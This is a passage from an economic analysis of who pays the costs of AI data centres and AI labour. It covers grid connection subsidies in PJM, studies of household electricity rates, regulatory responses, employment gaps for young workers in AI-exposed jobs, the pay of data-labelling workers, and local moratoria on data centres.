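Most data centres buy power from the grid, and other customers often help pay to connect them. *Connection Costs Loophole Costs Customers Over $4 Billion to Connect Data Centers* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2025) examined the plans of electricity companies in seven states served by PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. In 2024 these companies won approval for 130 projects whose only purpose was to connect data centres, at a total cost of $4.36 billion. The data centre's owner paid in only six of the 130 cases.

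The total is the cost of building the lines, which customers repay over many years, so it did not all appear on their 2024 bills. Virginia accounted for almost $2 billion of the total and Ohio for $1.3 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for tighter rules, later reported another $3 billion for 2025.

Jacobs (2025), in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, traces the cost of serving one Maryland customer from the local electricity company's plan to household rates. The customer wanted 300 megawatts, as much as a city uses, and the company planned new equipment for it costing $20.8 million plus another $14.6 million. The company presented the plan at a PJM meeting for information only, since PJM does not have to approve local projects. The two sums then went into PJM's regional plan and from there into the company's total transmission costs, which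 the federal government regulates. State officials saw only that total when they set household rates, so they could not tell that one customer had caused part of it.

The rules that allow this were written when a new data centre usually needed less than 10 megawatts and could use existing local wires. Electricity companies also have little reason to object, because they earn a return on what they invest in the grid and would earn less if the data centre paid in advance.

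A large new customer can still lower everyone's bills, because it helps pay for the existing grid. Suppose a grid costs $100,000 a year and its customers use 1,000 units of electricity, so they pay $100 per unit. A data centre then adds 250 units and needs a new line. The table shows the charge per unit for everyone else.

| Yearly cost of the new line | All customers share it | The data centre pays for it |
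|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $92 | $80 |
| $40,000 | $112 | $80 |

With the cheaper line, households pay less than before, but they still subsidise the data centre and would pay even less if it covered the cost of its own connection. The Union of Concerned Scientists could therefore be right about the subsidy even where bills have fallen. Real rates depend on many other things, including how much electricity each customer uses when demand is highest.

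### Whether data centres have raised bills

Data centres may have lowered household electricity rates across the United States as a whole. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that from 2015 to 2024, a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity reduced the average household rate by about 0.4%. It also estimates that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by about 6%. The study comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies help to fund, but other work is consistent with it. According to the American Public Power Association, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024.

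The evidence is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data centre. The Berkeley laboratory also treats the PJM region as an exception to its finding.

In that region, demand has grown faster than supply. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and customers pay the resulting price through their bills. According to Bloomberg Law's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025), PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres added $16.1 billion to the cost of two auctions. That is much more than the cost of the new lines. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse the fall in rates they found.

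*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models how 371 data centres that companies have announced for 2030 would affect electricity costs in Texas. In one representative case, household power costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Just over two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. The real increase will be smaller if companies do not build everything they have announced.

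Most of that increase would remain even if data centres paid for their own lines. When wholesale prices rise, the owners of existing power plants gain much of what households lose, so the loss is mostly a pecuniary externality of the kind that Pigou set aside. Households still end up with less money, and few own power plants whose gains would offset the loss.

Zhou and colleagues found that building gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. Power from the grid spreads the cost of a data centre over millions of bills. A nearby gas plant can lower those bills, but it can also concentrate pollution on the people who live around it, as it has in Southaven. Good pollution controls would avoid much of this conflict.

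### Whether electricity customers can resist

Households cannot choose another grid, but they have people to speak for them. Many states pay an official consumer advocate, and elected politicians worry about electricity bills. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees transmission between states. In June 2026 it ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify their rules for large users or change them, partly to stop other customers from paying for upgrades that a large user needs.

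Advocates from five states complained that the order to PJM did not settle who pays for these upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In September the commission objected to how PJM wanted to divide the cost of buying extra capacity. The Energy Department agreed with the commission (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). The department cited a pledge by companies to protect households from the costs of large users, but the pledge is voluntary.

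The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does not always side with households. In October it rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to cut back power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. It said the plan interfered with the states' authority and appeared to discriminate (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

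All six grid operators have proposed rules that would make large users pay deposits and sign contracts that cover the cost of upgrades. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals, which differ in their details by region and are not yet final.

Some states have moved faster by setting special tariffs for data centres. Since 2025, new data centres in central Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a company asks for a new line and then abandons the project. Jacobs points out that such tariffs do not by themselves change who pays for the line. Maryland has gone further with a law requiring electricity companies to record these connection costs separately, so that officials can charge them to the right customer.

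### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have begun to search employment records for signs that AI is replacing workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, as in programming or customer service. The paper did not find that AI had displaced workers in general.

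The 19% gap is a difference between two groups and does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If each group began with 100 people and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave 89 in the more exposed group. Employers could reach that number without dismissing anyone. Workers leave the age group when they turn 26, so a firm that hires fewer graduates will have fewer young staff within a few years.

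When AI leads a firm not to hire someone, that person will find the loss hard to resist. They cannot strike or negotiate over redundancy pay as employees can, and they probably do not know that AI was the reason. The firm saves a salary, and its older employees may gain too if AI makes their experience more valuable.

Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody will train in person, or may have moved the work to cheaper countries. Either would reduce junior hiring in the same occupations at roughly the same time. The best test is whether the pattern also appears in exposed jobs that people have to do on site. In an earlier version of their research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it after leaving out jobs suited to remote work, so remote work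 probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it.

Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which is reassuring but compatible with the gap. If 200 of every 1,000 graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, a 19% fall removes 38 of those jobs. If 30 of those 38 graduates find other work, unemployment rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. The 30 might earn less than they had expected, and the unemployment rate would not include that loss. But if AI had closed off most graduate careers, unemployment would probably have jumped.

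The evidence so far therefore shows a moderate loss to one group of workers, with some doubt about the cause. It does not yet show the collapse in wages that occurs in models of full automation.

### The people who prepare AI's training data

AI companies also depend on people who label images, rate a model's answers and check disturbing material. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of these workers in the United States. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about paying their bills.

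The percentages may not hold for the whole industry, because the sample of 160 is small and a survey by a union may attract people who are unhappy with their jobs. The survey also leaves out data workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where pay is usually much lower.

These workers' low pay reflects a poor disagreement point, because many of them would have even less without the work. It is not in itself an external cost, since they agreed to their jobs. AI companies need data workers as a group but rarely any particular one, and in Mohseni's model, suppliers in this position undercut each other. Many work for contractors, so they would have to bargain with the contractor rather than the company that benefits from their labels. A union could help by letting them withhold their work together, though a contractor might respond by moving the tasks abroad.

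Data workers have little leverage, even though the companies that use their work are among the richest in the world and could not have built their current models without it.

### Where local opposition has worked

Residents have done better when they could stop a data centre before it was built. About 70% of Americans say they would oppose one near them, according to a survey cited by Watten and colleagues. Local governments decide what companies may build on most land, so this opposition gives residents leverage.

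In 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. That year the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large project whose water needs had alarmed residents. The developer then pursued a revised plan on the same land, outside the city's control.

Other places have paused data center construction while they write new rules. Springfield, Missouri, adopted a moratorium, and a developer sued. KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the moratorium in November 2026 because the developer had not shown that the pause was causing irreparable harm. A month earlier, plaintiffs with ties to the same developer had won an order against a similar moratorium in Benton County, Missouri. New York has also recently adopted a moratorium, according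 to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site.

These pauses also have costs. A landowner loses a sale, builders lose work, and the town loses tax revenue that might have paid for its schools. Some residents lose a project they wanted because their neighbours opposed it.

The residents near the Southaven turbines were in a weaker position. Trailer-mounted turbines can arrive within months, and because Mississippi decided they needed no permit, the state held no permit review before they started running. Most of the people in the polluted area live in Tennessee and cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who allowed the turbines. The residents do have help from the NAACP and experienced lawyers, without whom there might be no case. At Colossus 1, where the residents and the officials were in the same county, public pressure got most of the turbines removed within months.

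Success in avoiding these costs seems to depend less on income than on whether the people who bear a cost can see it and whether a government that answers to them can refuse permission. Springfield succeeded although it is not a rich city, while households in Virginia, one of the richer states, helped to pay for 60 of the connection projects. A planned building the size of several football pitches is easier to see than a connection charge inside an electricity bill or a job that a firm decided not to advertise.

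Even a successful campaign against a data centre may only move its costs elsewhere. A company that abandons one town usually still wants a data centre, and has good reason to look next for a place that needs the money or is less able to object. The Memphis figures fit Boyce's prediction that costs keep falling on people with less power, but one site cannot confirm it. Researchers could test it by tracking where companies eventually build after their projects are cancelled.
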